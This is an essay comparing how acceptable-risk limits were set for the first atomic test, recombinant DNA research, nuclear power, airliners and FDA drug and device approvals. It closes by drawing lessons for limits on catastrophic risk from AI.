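In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton.

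In a 1959 article quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to her article, the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

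Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected this story. Bethe (1946) had told the public that atomic bombs were safe "by enormous margins" against igniting the air or the sea. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was impossible, so there had never been a probability to compare with a limit. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, quotes him as saying that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that in 2000 Bethe instead said Compton had made the number up.

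Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure of three in a million, because Compton never corrected the article. But Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. A 1946 Los Alamos report compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose, and found that the loss was always greater, but it gave no probability. The figure may therefore reflect Compton's memory of the decision more than the reasoning behind it.

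Bethe was right about the physics, but the evidence in 1945 was weaker than his later remarks suggest. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Scientists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

A calculated risk also leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. If 1 in 1,000 calculations of this quality contained a serious mistake, and a mistake in this one would have meant a 1% chance of ignition, that alone would add a risk of 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. Weapons scientists made a serious mistake in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in lithium and the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

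If Buck's account is right, the limit reflected one physicist's attitude, Compton's, and the public knew nothing about the danger. Compton had also approved the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago football field. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts Compton's reasoning that he should not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, to judge nuclear physics, because Hutchins was a lawyer. Hutchins could not have checked Fermi's estimate of p, but he was as well placed as Compton to say how much risk Chicago should bear.

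The case for taking the risk had also changed by the time of the test. Compton told Buck that even Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending humanity, which suggests he thought only a very large benefit could justify the risk. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. The United States was still at war with Japan, but a possible German bomb was no longer a reason to go ahead.

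Physicists were still setting their own limits on acceptable risk half a century later. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State would create a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to review the danger. They found strong theoretical reasons to dismiss it, but in their first report they also wrote that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent objected.

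Kent calculates that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the risk could be no more than about 1 in a quadrillion a year, even if future generations were given no weight. Compton's limit for a single test was three billion times as high. Kent wants institutions to agree on risk limits well before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it.

### Biologists at Asilomar and citizens in Cambridge

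In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues who feared that the altered bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop. In 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments. According to AI Impacts, they complied even though some disagreed.

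About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how research on recombinant DNA should proceed. They matched the precautions to how dangerous an experiment seemed, much as capability thresholds do for AI, and did not set a maximum probability of disaster. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, or bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. The conference advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then required the researchers it funded to follow guidelines based on this advice.

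The rules reflected the biologists' own caution. Berg later said the committee's members privately thought there was probably little or no risk, but nobody could say it was zero. If so, their caution looks more like ambiguity aversion than a high estimate of the risk. They had other motives too. Lawyers at the conference warned that scientists could be sued if their experiments hurt someone.

The experiments turned out to be mostly safe, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. In 2007 Berg said the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible when they had no data. The biologists' authority over the safety rules also let them choose which risks to discuss, and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda.

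In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged that authority. Harvard University wanted to build a more secure laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and some of its own scientists objected. After heated public hearings, the city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and set up a review board of residents. Its members included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a doctor, but no one who did recombinant DNA research. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, later described the episode in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

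The board spent about four months hearing evidence from both sides. It unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards and a city committee to oversee them. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977. The city's rules applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, including those without NIH money, which the federal guidelines did not cover.

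The citizens therefore chose a limit only somewhat stricter than the scientists' own. This is evidence against the fear that lay people will simply ban any frightening technology they hear about. But the board's members had months to study the subject, and their city stood to gain from the research. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Clear local rules may have helped, but so did the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

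### Nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to decide how safe a reactor should be. It held workshops in 1981, invited public comments on a draft in 1982, and tried out provisional goals from 1983. Koessler and colleagues cite this process as an example of public participation in setting a limit.

The final goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986, compare nuclear power with dangers people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or about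 1 in 500,000 a year.

The commissioners made the final choice, so the goals are mainly evidence of what officials thought the public would accept. The 1982 draft already contained the 0.1% figure. The goals also compare nuclear accidents with ordinary ones, although Slovic's work suggests people want stricter limits for hazards they dread.

Britain took a similar approach. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended that safety officials publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988). According to Koessler and colleagues, nuclear inspectors now treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, officials take the cost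 of further safety measures into account.

The public limit of 1 in 10,000 was roughly a British person's yearly chance of dying on the roads in the 1980s. Officials were therefore inferring what people would accept from the risks they already lived with, as Starr had in 1969. The Executive allowed 1 in 1,000 for workers, who have more choice about the danger and are paid for it. That is ten times the public limit, much less than the factor of 1,000 Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

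The worldwide accident record gives some reason to doubt the estimates that regulators compare with their limits. Alongside its goals for deaths, the NRC has used a target of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years and five had suffered such damage, or about one per 2,900 years. The comparison is rough because most of the five were outside the United States and three failed in the same disaster, at Fukushima in Japan. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since Three Mile Island.

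Fukushima also showed that a limit on deaths can leave out other serious harms. The accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed few of them, if any. A reactor could meet both American goals and still carry a substantial risk of making a town uninhabitable.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation has the strictest of the well-known industrial risk limits. Under 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

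European guidance explains how engineers arrived at this number.

1. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than this.
4. Engineers assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally gives each one a limit of one in a billion.

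The figure of 100 was arbitrary, according to the guidance. The limit applies to each possible failure separately, so the total risk depends on how many there are. If aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total, a possible failure at the limit has about a 5% chance of ever happening. With 100 such possible failures, the expected number of accidents is five.

Officials and engineers chose the limit, starting from the accident rate that earlier passengers had tolerated. Flying has since become far safer, partly because of the limit and partly because investigators study every crash and regulators act on what they find.

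The Boeing 737 MAX showed how a strict limit can fail. Its flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it did not class this failure as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. Boeing employees had done much of the safety assessment on the FAA's behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

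After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. The FAA's written limit on risk was therefore a poor guide to how much risk it would accept once grounding the fleet had become expensive.

### Patients who wanted more risk

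In the 1980s, many people with AIDS thought that the Food and Drug Administration was protecting them from the wrong danger. They expected to die within a few years, before new drugs would be proven safe and effective.

The FDA could approve a promising drug quickly. In a 1986 trial of AZT with 282 patients, 19 patients on a placebo died, compared with one on AZT. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987, within months of receiving the application. But patients also wanted access to other drugs whose trials had barely begun, and in October 1988 more than 1,000 people, led by the protest group ACT UP, surrounded the agency's headquarters.

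Over the next few years, the FDA changed its rules to give patients who could not join a trial access to some experimental drugs while the trials continued. From 1992 it could also approve a drug for a life-threatening disease on early evidence, such as a rise in immune cells, as long as the company later confirmed that patients benefited. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how activists learned enough about trial design to argue with the FDA's scientists.

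These patients could tolerate a high risk without liking gambling. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of surviving for two years, and a drug would raise this to 70% unless it killed him immediately. Taking it improves his chances as long as the risk of immediate death is below about 29%, since 0.71 × 70% is roughly 50%. An otherwise healthy person with a cold would refuse the same drug.

The results of the new policy were mixed. Earlier access to combinations of drugs helped cut American deaths from HIV by almost half between 1996 and 1997. But Concorde, a large European trial, found in the early 1990s that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms did not help them live longer. Activists disagreed about how quickly the FDA should approve drugs, and the loudest patients at a protest may not have had typical views. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged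 the FDA to require a larger trial before approving saquinavir, while other groups wanted it sooner.

The FDA later tried to measure such preferences instead of relying on the people who turned up. Martin Ho and colleagues, several of them FDA staff, surveyed 540 American adults with obesity for *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making* (2015). Respondents repeatedly chose between two imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in features including how much weight people would lose, how long the loss would last, the side effects and the risk of death.

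This method is called a *discrete-choice experiment*. If a respondent prefers a device with a greater risk of death because it brings greater weight loss, her choice helps show how much risk she would accept for the extra loss. With enough choices, researchers can calculate p*, the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given benefit. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10% of her body weight and keep it off for five years.

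The FDA used the survey results in January 2015, when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In its main trial, patients with a working device lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than those with an inactive one, short of the trial's target of 10 points. When the agency announced the approval, it cited the survey as evidence that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it offered.

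So the people exposed to a risk can be more tolerant of it than the body that regulates it. The survey doesn't show that most people with obesity would have chosen this implant, which sold poorly. The agency could still reasonably approve it for the minority who wanted it, because everyone else could decline.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The limits in these cases are hard to compare directly because they cover different periods and different groups of people.

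| Case | Who chose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic test | Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in 1 million for the test |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then citizens in Cambridge | No number |
| American nuclear power | Commissioners, after consultation | About 1 in 2 million a year for a prompt accidental death near a plant |
| British nuclear power | Safety officials | 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable; 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable |
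| Airliners | Engineers and officials | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure |
| Obesity devices | Risk-tolerant patients | 1 in 10,000 for losing about 10% of body weight for five years |

Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be at the British limit for an individual, but the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year. A limit on individual risk is therefore not enough for AI. American rules for rocket launches avoid this problem by also limiting the expected total. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1 million risk of becoming a casualty from a launch, and the expected number of casualties among the public must be no more than 0.0001.

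Aviation's limit works because engineers know how often pumps and sensors fail, and airlines provide millions of hours of new evidence every year. Reactor designers have much less experience of severe accidents, which is one reason their estimates are less reliable. AI developers are worse off still, because they may replace a model before anyone has learned how often it fails. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was also easier to settle than fears about AI. Nitrogen behaves the same way in every test, so the measurements at Oak Ridge applied to all later bombs, whereas a good result for one AI model is weak evidence about its successor.

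The harm from most of these technologies is also limited. A single airliner crash kills at most several hundred people, and regulators can then ground the rest of the fleet, as they eventually did with the 737 MAX. After a global catastrophe caused by AI, there might be no opportunity to correct the rules. The atomic test and the early DNA experiments are better comparisons in this respect, but in both cases a small number of scientists could stop the work. Berg wrote in 2008 that another Asilomar would be much harder to arrange because so many biologists by then worked for companies. Many of the people who build frontier AI also work for companies.

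The patients who pressed the FDA would have received both a new drug's benefits and most of its harm. AI's beneficiaries are much harder to identify, and its promised benefits are so broad that they can seem to justify very loose limits. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he might accept a risk of catastrophe as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is almost 7,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton, and most of the people exposed to the risk may care much less about those questions than he does.

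A dying patient who takes an experimental drug rarely endangers other people, but if he could approve a powerful AI model in the hope of a cure, they would share the risk. The FDA's method would suit an AI system that could harm only its users, such as a diet planner. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, researchers would also need to survey people who don't use it, and those who refused the risk would still face it even if they never used the model.
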